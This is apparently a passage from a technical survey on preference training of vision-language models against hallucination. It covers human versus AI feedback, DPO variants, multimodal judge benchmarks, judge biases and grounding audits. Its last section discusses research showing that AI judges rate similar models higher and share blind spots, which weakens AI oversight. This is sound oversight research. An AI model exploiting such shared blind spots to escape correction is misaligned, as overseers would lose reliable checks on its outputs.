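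Another of their experiments compares training on GPT-4V's judgments with training on its writing. GPT-4V is one of the twelve models in the pool, and its answers had the highest average rating. But when the researchers always marked its answer as the preferred one, Qwen-VL-Chat's MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.89 to 2.81. Training on GPT-4V's ratings, with the full dataset, raised the score to 3.02. These are small differences on 96 questions, but they suggest that the highest-rated answers aren't necessarily the best ones to train on.

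RLHF-V contains a stronger example. When Yu, Yao and colleagues trained their finished model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, it named 1.8 times as many objects, but its hallucination rate on MHumanEval rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The model had learned to give more detail than it could support from the image.

### Three runs on the same prompts

This makes it easier to interpret Yu and colleagues' direct comparison. All three runs used LLaVA-1.5 7B and prompts from RLHF-V:

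| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Object HalBench answers with a hallucination | AMBER questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Another model's original answer | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Human correction | The student's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
| The student's own | The student's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |

In the last run, LLaVA-NeXT chose between the student's answers by checking their claims. The middle run is the earlier test, which replaced the answers LLaVA-NeXT preferred with human-written ones. The human-written answers were more accurate, so better AI judgments can't explain why the student hallucinated more. Changing the preferred text produced most of the gap between human and AI feedback.

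The human data was also a poor match for this student. Yu and colleagues found that the released RLHF-V data contains no answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B. Muffin generated 38.7% of the answers, the original LLaVA 28.8%, and three other models the rest. Across MMHal-Bench's eight question types, LLaVA-1.5's scores had almost no correlation with Muffin's (−0.09) or the original LLaVA's (−0.08), so these models tend to fail on different things. The correlations are rough because there are only eight types, with 12 questions in each.

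OmniLMM's scores, by contrast, correlated with LLaVA-1.5's at 0.81. That may be why preference pairs made from OmniLMM's answers also worked well for LLaVA-1.5. "On-policy" is therefore partly a matter of degree, and another model's answers can be useful if that model makes similar mistakes.

### Why the student's own text helps

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer a mathematical explanation. DPO holds the student close to its reference model, and a student can't give much probability to an answer that the reference considers nearly impossible without moving far away from it. The training steps run into the same problem. The size of each step is proportional to

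$$\sigma\big(\beta h(y_l)-\beta h(y_w)\big),$$

which is 0.5 at the start. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference gives a human-written answer a probability of $e^{-200}$. If training raises this to $e^{-140}$ while the rejected answer's probability stays the same, $h(y_w)$ is 60 and the factor falls to $\sigma(-6)$, or about 0.0025. The student then learns almost nothing more from this pair, even though it would still practically never write the answer.

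Yang, Luo and colleagues go too far in concluding that a student can never learn from such answers. Any particular long answer is improbable, including the student's own. For example, if a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 60%, the whole answer has a probability of about $e^{-51}$. The student also doesn't need to reproduce a correction exactly to learn not to invent benches. Human corrections of other models' answers did lower LLaVA-1.5's rate well below its original 54.5%.

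Their remedy, OPA-DPO, makes the corrected text more familiar to the student before preference training:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4V compares the answer with the image and a reference answer, and makes minimal corrections.
3. The student trains to reproduce both the corrected answer and the reference answer.
4. This updated student becomes the new reference model for DPO, which favors the corrected and reference answers over the original.

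The experiments used 4,800 examples, and the feedback from GPT-4V was the same with and without step 3. The table shows the share of answers that contained a hallucination.

| Training | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Step 3 only | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO without step 3 | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
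| Both | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

Adding step 3 roughly halves the rate reached with DPO alone. But step 3 is also extra training on good answers, which helps even without DPO. On AMBER, the 7B student gained 11.5 points from step 3 alone, 12.1 from DPO alone and 23.1 from both, which is about the sum expected if the two improvements were unrelated. The 13B student is better evidence for the explanation. It gained 10.4 points from step 3 alone and 4.3 from DPO alone but 19.0 from both, so step 3 apparently made DPO more effective.

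The reference answers in these experiments were the ones open models had preferred in Yu and colleagues' dataset, so OPA-DPO builds on open-model feedback as well as GPT-4V's corrections. Nam and Jeong (2026) retested the 7B models in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, and RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO each hallucinated in 8.6% of Object HalBench answers. On CV-Bench, a test of general visual ability, the original student scored 61.9%, OPA-DPO 59.5% and RLAIF-V 42.4%.

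### Errors that sampling can't remove

If a student model trains only on its own answers and invents the same bench in every one, no preference pair can teach it to leave the bench out, however accurate the labeler is. A correction can remove the bench from the preferred answer. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, add that two answers from one model are often so similar that the student learns little from the difference.

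Zhao and Li propose a compromise in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4V, writes a short hint about the error and the student rewrites its own answer. The new answer contains outside information but keeps the student's style. Zhao and Li call this fully on-policy, but the student is less likely to produce the rewritten answer without the hint, which is absent during DPO training. The rewritten answer is probably still closer to the student's usual output than an answer written by a person.

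Nam and Jeong use a similar idea. An image generator redraws the picture from the student's captions, and a judge compares the results with the original. The hint is a list of objects that keep appearing in these comparisons. The student writes new answers with this list in its prompt, and the judge picks the best and worst. The student, LLaVA-1.5 7B, then hallucinated in 4.0% of its Object HalBench answers, less than half the rate of RLAIF-V or OPA-DPO in the same tests. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which is newer than the student and about ten times as large, so this isn't peer feedback.

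### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A clean comparison of human and AI judges would have people and a model label the same pairs of answers from one student, then train two copies of that student with identical settings, one on each set of labels. LLaVA-RLHF covers only the human half of this experiment. People compared answers from the student's own starting version, but no model labeled the same pairs.

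To test corrections separately, researchers would need to have people and a model each edit the same answers from the student model. Comparing these edits with rankings of the unedited answers would show whether the student learns more from corrections than from rankings.

Human and model labels might produce similar students even if the human labels were clearly more accurate. Suppose people label 95% of pairs correctly, the model labels 85% correctly, and all of the errors are random. By the earlier formula for the best margin, $\log(q/(1-q))$, the student should favor the better answer in both cases, by 2.9 with human labels and 1.7 with the model's. Human labels should have an advantage mainly where the model makes the same mistake every time, so the test would need enough of these cases and human graders who took no part in the labeling.

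The main obstacle to using human feedback is probably repeated work rather than money. At LLaVA-RLHF's price, one human comparison for each of the 16,000 prompts in Yu and colleagues' four rounds would cost $4,800. But the annotators would have to start again after every round and for every new student model, because each model makes different mistakes.

### Combining human and AI feedback

Human and AI feedback can also work together. Yu and colleagues found that adding the RLHF-V corrections to their own data further reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination on Object HalBench. This fits the idea that people can correct errors that the student repeats in every answer or that its labeler misses, although the researchers didn't check which errors disappeared.

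Human feedback datasets have also grown. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected 120,000 human-labeled comparisons covering images, video and safety, more than 80 times the number of corrections in RLHF-V. Training LLaVA-OneVision 7B on this data, with a method that gives clearer preferences more weight, improved its conversational ability by 19.5% and its safety by 60%.

According to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), the answers in MM-RLHF come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three open models with 72 billion parameters, so the 7B student may have learned from these models' writing as well as from the human preferences. The results show that text from other models can still be useful when the aim is broader than reducing hallucination.

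### The human work behind AI feedback

"AI feedback" usually depends on human input at some stage. Skywork-VL Reward, for example, was trained partly on human comparisons. Two of the twelve models that generated answers for VLFeedback were versions of LLaVA-RLHF, which had already been trained on human preferences. Yu and colleagues used a version of OmniLMM that had not yet been trained on human feedback, but many of their prompts came from datasets that people had built.

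Feedback labeled "human" can also involve AI, because the label refers only to who made the final judgment. GPT-4 wrote some of the prompts for RLHF-V, and LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons were based on synthetic conversations.

Evaluation relies on people most of all. Yu and colleagues considered having GPT-4V grade answers for their RefoMB benchmark from the images, but found that it misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. Instead, they paid annotators to correct and extend draft descriptions of 120 images over at least three rounds. A text-only GPT-4 grades answers against the finished descriptions, which average 706 words. A human annotator who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 96.

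## How accurate are multimodal judges, and do they look at the image?

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with people's. Each item in a judge benchmark has an image, a prompt and two answers, and human annotators or a known solution determine which answer is better. A judge that guessed would be right half the time. Researchers also vary the order of the two answers, as Xiong and colleagues did with LLaVA-Critic.

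*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs that small models find hard. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) was designed for breadth, and hired experts checked most of the longer answers. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) adds tasks in which the answer is an image.

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the answers are | Best judge in the original tests |
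|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Conversation, descriptions, reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 67.2% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | The same, plus code, short answers and safety questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 72.0% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | New images, edited images, text mixed with images, reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.3% |

The benchmarks use different pairs, so the rising scores don't measure progress. On the newest benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored between 74% and 80% on each of the four tasks in January 2026. Hu and colleagues report a human score above 90%, which is the rate at which annotators agreed with one another. On the three tasks that involve making images, annotators agreed about 95% of the time, but only after the researchers had discarded about half of the pairs, including those with strong disagreement or no clear preference. The researchers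 had also removed pairs on which nine model judges nearly all gave the same verdict. On an unfiltered sample, people would agree less often and the models would probably do better.

The reasoning task is the closest of the four to labeling a student's answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5% on it and GPT-5 scored 70.2%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL 30B, scored 57.3%, while the 72-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored 50.0% and 47.5%. Models like these often serve as peer labelers, but their accuracy on hard reasoning was close to chance.

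Labelers also tend to face harder comparisons than the average benchmark pair, because on-policy training compares two answers from the same student. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 70.4% of the time when both images in a pair came from the same generator, and 79.7% when they came from different ones. The other leading judges showed the same pattern on all three image-making tasks. On the reasoning task, the difference was small and its direction varied.

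Asking a judge the same question several times barely helps. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.5%. If its errors had been independent across attempts, the vote would have been right more than 90% of the time. Qwen3-VL gained nothing, and in Li and colleagues' tests the 72-billion-parameter Molmo lost 2.6 points with five votes instead of one. So most of a judge's mistakes are consistent, and training on more pairs doesn't average them out.

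Benchmark accuracy predicts how useful a judge is for best-of-N selection. Li and colleagues had six judges choose among eight answers to college-level questions, and the correlation between benchmark score and improvement was above 0.9 for both student models. GPT-4o, the best judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision 7B's score from 35.7% to 52.5%. But GPT-4o can also solve many of these questions itself, so the correlation may partly reflect general ability.

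### How a judge can score below 50%

On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL 7B is right only 21.8% of the time, so reversing all its verdicts would give 78.2%. The low accuracy is mostly due to how Li and colleagues chose the pairs.

They had four small models, including Qwen2-VL 7B, judge each pair from existing preference datasets three times. They kept the 3,785 pairs that every model got wrong in most of its three judgments. Human checkers then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, which left 932. The other 318 pairs, which test reasoning, did not go through this filter.

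If a judge scores far below 50% on a test made entirely of its own past mistakes, it is repeating those mistakes. The score is little guide to its accuracy on ordinary pairs. A judge that is right on 90% of ordinary pairs and always repeats its verdicts would score zero on such a test. If its mistakes had been coin flips, it would score about 50% on the second attempt. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random instead, Gemini models scored above 95%.

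The four filtering models did not include Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but they did include its predecessor, which scored 19.1%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B evidently still makes many of the same mistakes.

The filter also undermines Li and colleagues' conclusion that perception is the main bottleneck for judges. They based this on judges making more errors about which objects were present than about reasoning. GPT-4o mini, for example, was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs about the existence of objects, while the average error rate for reasoning was 41.8%. But they had selected the perception pairs because small models failed them and had not done the same for the reasoning pairs, so this comparison can't show whether perception is the bottleneck.

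A judge that consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer can score below 50% even without such a filter. Multimodal RewardBench includes photographs of people with questions like "Is this person rich or poor?", for which the better answer is "unclear". LLaVA-1.5 13B picked that answer 20.1% of the time and Llama 3.2 11B 20.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro picked it 94.5% of the time. The weaker judges apparently preferred a definite answer even though the photograph couldn't support one.

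### What training adds to a small judge

Comparing Skywork-VL Reward with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the model it started from, shows how much training as a judge can add. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, list their VL-RewardBench scores alongside those of larger models and of their own judge, VL-MDR, which also starts from Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
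|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.3% | 21.8% | 54.6% |
| Skywork-VL Reward 7B | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% |
| VL-MDR 7B | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 48.1% | 46.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% |

Training added 58 points on the hallucination pairs, and the small trained judge beat a general model ten times its size. But Skywork-VL Reward gained only 6 points on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. The 58-point gain partly reflects how thoroughly training removed a particular set of mistakes.

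The measured gain from training also depends on how researchers question the untrained model. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the default starting point for its judges. The untrained version, which only had to name the better answer, scored 58.3% on the same hallucination pairs. Training raised that to 77.2%, a gain of 19 points instead of 58.

Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of judge on the same roughly 200,000 preference pairs, so their comparison of methods is the fairest. The VL-RewardBench figures are averages over the benchmark's three categories.

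| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Names the better answer, untrained | 58.7% | 53.1% |
| Names the better answer, trained | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| Gives each answer a score | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| Writes a critique, then gives a score | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Reasons at length, then names the better answer | 76.8% | 71.4% |

The judge that gives scores is an ordinary reward model. A small network, the reward head, replaces the layer that would normally produce words and turns the model's internal state into one number, $r(y\mid x)$. Training minimizes

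$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w\mid x)-r(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

which has the same form as the DPO loss, with the judge's score in place of $\beta h$. The design of the head matters more than one might expect. Overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 71.2% with a single layer and 76.5% with two layers and a nonlinear function between them, but a third layer brought it back down to 71.4%.

Scoring judges take little compute to run, but they can learn unwanted patterns from their training data. On Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias questions, Zhang and colleagues' scoring judge got 42.9%, compared with 77.6% for the untrained model and 99.6% for the judge that reasons at length. Someone choosing a judge by its overall score would miss this weakness.

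VL-MDR tries to make the score less opaque. It predicts which 3 of 21 criteria matter for a given image and question, scores the answer on each, and adds the results with weights that also depend on the question:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the raw score on criterion $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its weight, which is zero for the 18 criteria left out. For a question about how many people are on a bench, the three remaining criteria might be counting, location and relations between objects. VL-MDR also had help from stronger models, since Chen and colleagues used three much larger open models to label the criteria. They kept the 321,000 pairs (out of 414,000) on which all three models agreed with the original preference.

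Four of the seven datasets used for its training data also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench, so similar material, or even some of the same pairs, could account for part of its score. For comparison, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports an overall score of 65.8% for another 7-billion-parameter scoring judge, while VL-MDR and Skywork-VL Reward both reach 73%.

A judge can also learn without human preferences or other outside labels. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (December 2025), an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model produces pairs of answers that are meant to differ in quality, judges them, and trains on its own reasoning when its verdict matches the intended order. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38% to 51%, which is still far below that of judges trained on large preference datasets.

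### Reading the image correctly and still choosing the wrong answer

A judge may give a wrong verdict because it misreads the image, or it may read the image correctly and fail to use that information. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes.

In one study, researchers took a correct answer and changed only a visual detail, such as a color or a count, leaving the writing and reasoning intact. If the judge scored the altered answer at least as high as the original, they counted this as an error and asked the judge directly about the detail. If it got this question wrong too, they attributed the error to misreading the image. If it got the question right, they concluded that the answer's text had misled it.

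| Judge | Correct | Misread the image | Read it correctly but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge 7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge 7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of Qwen2.5-VL's errors therefore came after it had read the image correctly. The split is approximate, because a model can guess the right answer to a direct question and because a tie between the two answers counts as an error. But it is consistent with claim checking's advantage over whole-answer grading, since the two methods differ in roughly the same way as asking a model directly and having it judge.

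Perception-Judge is Flex-Judge after training on 3,000 examples, so Flex-Judge is the fair baseline. The error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Each example has three versions of an answer: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both vision and reasoning. The researchers introduced the errors on purpose, so the correct ranking is known in advance. During GRPO training, the judge ranks the three versions and receives a reward of 1 for the correct order, 2/3 for an order with one pair of neighbors swapped, 1/3 for an order two such swaps away, and 0 for the exact reverse.

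The untrained judges rejected answers with both visual and reasoning errors with above 80% accuracy, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 points when the only error was visual. The faulty reasoning had been helping them identify bad answers.

The benefit is much smaller on ordinary pairs. The same training raised accuracy against human preferences only from 62.3% to 64.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, an older benchmark, with ties excluded. In a separate test with 10,000 examples, Park and colleagues reached 64.1% by training on ordinary preference pairs and 64.8% with their altered answers and ranking reward. The judge mostly learns to catch the kind of error that the special data contains. That may still be useful in a labeler meant to reduce hallucination.

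### A preference for the fuller answer

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tried something simpler and took the image away. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. Across six judges and both benchmarks, the image never added more than about 4 points, and in two cases the judge did slightly better without it. (Zou and colleagues corrected some of the human labels, so their scores differ from other published ones.)

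If the image adds so little, the judges must get most of their accuracy from the text. The researchers suspected that judges favor the more informative answer, the one with more explanation, context or detail. To test this, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They then compared a judge's accuracy when people preferred that answer with its accuracy when people preferred the other one. They call the difference informativeness bias.

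GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge was 85.3% when the fuller answer was better and 26.3% when it was worse. The fuller answer was worse in only 32% of pairs, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy is higher than the roughly 56% it would score if the two cases were equally common.

Length explains only part of this bias. When Zou and colleagues used only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. GPT-4o's figure may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o also decided which answers were more informative and its verdicts as a judge could reflect the same preferences, but other judges had large biases too. People sometimes prefer a shorter answer because it is clearer, so not every pair in the harder group tests accuracy about the image.

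In their reasoning task, Hu and colleagues found a related preference for answers that include sketches or marked-up images over text-only answers. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when only the better answer contained an image and 38.9% when only the worse one did. The gap was 17.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro, so a stronger judge can still have this bias, though much less of it.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, makes the judge correct the answers before it compares them. The judge rewrites both candidates to fit the image, removing claims it can't support, and merges them into one reference text. It then compares the original answers with this reference. They also tried a plainer version in which the judge answers the question by itself and uses that answer as the reference. For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, the results were:

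| Method | Fuller answer is better | Fuller answer is worse | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Its own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

A judge that uses its own answer as the reference rejects correct details that answer omits. BIRCH avoids this by starting its reference from the candidates' claims. It roughly doubles the time per verdict. The gains were smaller for weak models, at 2.6 to 3.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 13B and LLaVA-1.6 34B, because a judge can't correct errors it doesn't find. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong more than half the time when the fuller answer was the worse one.

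Scoring an answer by counting its false claims is less prone to this bias, because extra detail can never raise the score. Judges that compare whole answers, such as LLaVA-Critic, can still reward extra detail.

### Editing the image to see whether the verdict changes

Removing the image and measuring the change in accuracy can miss the image's effect on a judge, because accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change if the image corrects some and makes others wrong. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tracked individual verdicts instead and showed how easily comparing accuracy can mislead.

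Suppose a chart has a bar at 40 and a written solution reads it as 60. The solution is wrong. Now edit the chart so that the bar really is at 60, and leave the text alone. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. Because some judges change their verdicts after any alteration, the researchers also saved the original image again in a way that left its content the same, and subtracted the share of verdicts that this changed. The result is the grounding score:

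$$\text{grounding}=\Pr[\text{verdict changes after the edit}]-\Pr[\text{verdict changes after re-saving}]$$

A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. But a judge that read the original chart correctly can also score near 0 if it misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a second measure, detection, which is the share of cases in which the judge, given the unedited image, scores a correct solution higher than the one containing the visual error. A judge that ignored the image would do this at most half the time.

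They tested nine judges on four sets of questions. These are averages for six of them:

| Judge | Grounding | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM 8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Under some simplifying assumptions, the difference between the two measures reveals how often a judge read the original detail but missed the edited one. The main assumption is that a verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading of the detail matches the text. Detection then equals the judge's accuracy in reading the original image, and the rate of changed verdicts equals its accuracy in reading the edited one, so

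$$\text{missed edits}=\text{detection}-\text{grounding}-\Pr[\text{verdict changes after re-saving}].$$

GPT-4o's detection score is 0.22 higher than its grounding score. Re-saving the image accounts for 0.09 of that gap, and missed edits account for the other 0.13. On the two larger question sets, with about 100 questions each, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

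An auditor who looked only at grounding could reject a judge that does use the image. Of the 36 combinations of judge and question set, six had a grounding score below 0.20 but detection above one half. In the most extreme, Llama 3.2 Vision detected the error in all 22 science questions but had a grounding score of exactly 0. It may not have missed the edits, however. When Khanbayov and Kurban later measured the judges' readings directly, they found that scores on these science questions moved after the edit, but not far enough to change the verdict.

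The evidence that judges use the image is stronger for some judges than for others. Gemini 3.5 Flash and VisualPRM have detection rates far above one half. But when Khanbayov and Kurban ran five of the judges on the text alone, the highest detection rate was 0.64, so an average of 0.63 or 0.65 is not very convincing by itself. The averages are even less certain because two of the question sets have only 16 and 22 items.

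These results are compatible with Zou and colleagues' findings. The two solutions in the audit are nearly identical except for one visual detail, so judges can't favor a fuller answer. Judges seem able to use the image when the answers differ little otherwise, but seem to give it too little weight when one answer is more detailed. If so, they should judge preference pairs from the same student, with similar length and style, more accurately than pairs from different models, at least on visual facts. Hu and colleagues' finding that judges do worse when comparing images from the same generator suggests the opposite, but those pairs may be closer in quality.

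Neither of the audit's measures predicted how well a judge would choose among several answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a low grounding score, but on chart questions it picked an answer with a visual error only 11% of the time, compared with 42% for VisualPRM and 71% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Eight judges are too few to rule out a connection, but a research group choosing a labeler would do better to test candidates on a sample of its own student model's answers than to rely on these measures.

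## Do judges share blind spots with the models they train?

A judge's accuracy shows how many mistakes it makes, but which mistakes it makes also matters for training. Suppose a student makes 100 false claims about a set of images, and the judge accepts 40 of them. If training removes every claim that the judge rejects, 40 false claims remain. When the judge checks the student again, it will count a drop from 60 false claims to none, while a person would count a drop from 100 to 40.

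Suppose instead that the judge misses at random, with a 40% chance of missing each false claim on each check. The first round again leaves 40 false claims, but the second leaves about 16 and the third about 6. Random misses only slow training down. A shared error produces no corrective signal in any round, so more images and samples don't reduce it.

A judge with higher overall accuracy can still produce worse training labels if it accepts more of the student's false claims. Say the student makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. One judge accepts 40 of the false claims and all of the true ones, so it is 96% accurate. Another accepts only 20 of the false claims but wrongly rejects 90 true ones, so it is 89% accurate. Training on the first judge's verdicts leaves twice as many false claims uncorrected, although training on the second's would make the student lose some accurate detail.

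After four rounds of training with LLaVA-NeXT as the labeler, Yu and colleagues' student model still hallucinated in 65 of the 146 answers that people checked. More rounds with LLaVA-NeXT should help if it rejects most of the false claims in those answers, but are pointless if it accepts most of them.

### Where shared errors could come from

A student and its judge may share blind spots because they use the same image encoder, learned from the same captions or synthetic data, or belong to the same model family. They may also have learned the same word associations. The experiments so far provide mostly indirect evidence about these explanations.

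LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT both use a CLIP encoder, so both miss details that CLIP doesn't register. The MMVP benchmark tests such details with pairs of images that look different to people but that CLIP encodes almost identically. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the questions about both images correctly. In Nam and Jeong's tests, training LLaVA-1.5 7B on LLaVA-NeXT's claim checks greatly reduced its hallucination but raised its MMVP score only from 23.3% to 24.0%. The gain is one pair out of 150, and the final score is about what guessing would give.

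A shared encoder would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. SENTINEL, which gets its feedback from object detectors instead of a vision-language model, raised the same student's MMVP score only to 24.6%. If the student's own encoder loses a visual detail, feedback from a judge that detects it may not help the student learn it.

Most errors don't seem to start in the encoder. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to test whether a model had encoded the visual evidence needed for the right answer. They estimate that the model had encoded the evidence but didn't use it in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6 7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Spatial arrangement may be an exception, since *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that encoders often fail to capture it. A judge with a different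 encoder would therefore address only a minority of errors.

The most direct evidence on images comes from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026), which tested whether different models ignore the image on the same questions. Zhang blurred the part of the image that each question was about and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Zhang then ranked the questions by the size of that change for each of six models and compared the rankings. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) averaged 0.51 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.37 for pairs from different families, so most of the overlap remained when the family changed.

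The models from different families also had different encoders, and the blur was detectable in those encoders. On 83 questions where blurring barely affected one of the models, probes on the six encoders could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang suspects that the models ignore the same images because their encoders all learned by matching images to captions. Shared language priors would explain it at least as well, because any model may answer a question with an obvious answer without using the image.

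However, how much a model relies on the image doesn't reliably predict whether it answers correctly. On POPE, Qwen3-VL 8B got 10.5% of the questions wrong in the fifth where blurring the image mattered least, and none in the fifth where it mattered most. On MMVP the pattern was reversed, with error rates of 15% and 25%. The correlations are only a rough guide to how many mistakes two models share.

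### Similar models as judges and as teachers

The best-known study of shared errors used text. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone doesn't inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), subtracts this expected agreement:

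$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If the two 90%-accurate models give definite answers to two-option questions and agree on 91% of them, $\kappa_p$ is $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.5.

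Goel and colleagues first tested nine models as judges of 39 others. Each model answered the same difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave the model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The judge then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a solution. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy could explain part of this, since better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

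Their second experiment repeated the weak-to-strong setup of Burns and colleagues with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also learned everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

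The student recovered about 46% of the gap between its supervisor's performance and the performance it would reach if trained on true labels. It gained more on tasks where its errors overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after correcting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Overlap therefore probably explains a modest part of the variation in gain.

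The student trained by the supervisor also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues interpret this as knowledge passed from supervisor to student. Some of it may be luck, since a second training run on true labels would also fix some of the first run's mistakes.

In a study of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that also holds for vision-language models, finding a judge with different blind spots will get harder as the models improve.

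The first result should carry over to images, because a judge that can't detect an error will miss it in any medium. The second is less certain to carry over. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor supplies the answer, so it can teach the student something new. A judge of preference pairs only chooses between the student's own answers and can't add a fact that neither contains. If the judge knows things the student doesn't, that knowledge helps only by letting it reject false claims. These results are also all correlations on multiple-choice questions. As Goel and colleagues point out, showing cause and effect would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

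It helps if the model that writes the answers is similar to the student, as OmniLMM's pairs for LLaVA-1.5 suggested. Ideally, the student itself would write the answers, and a model that fails on different questions than the student would judge them.

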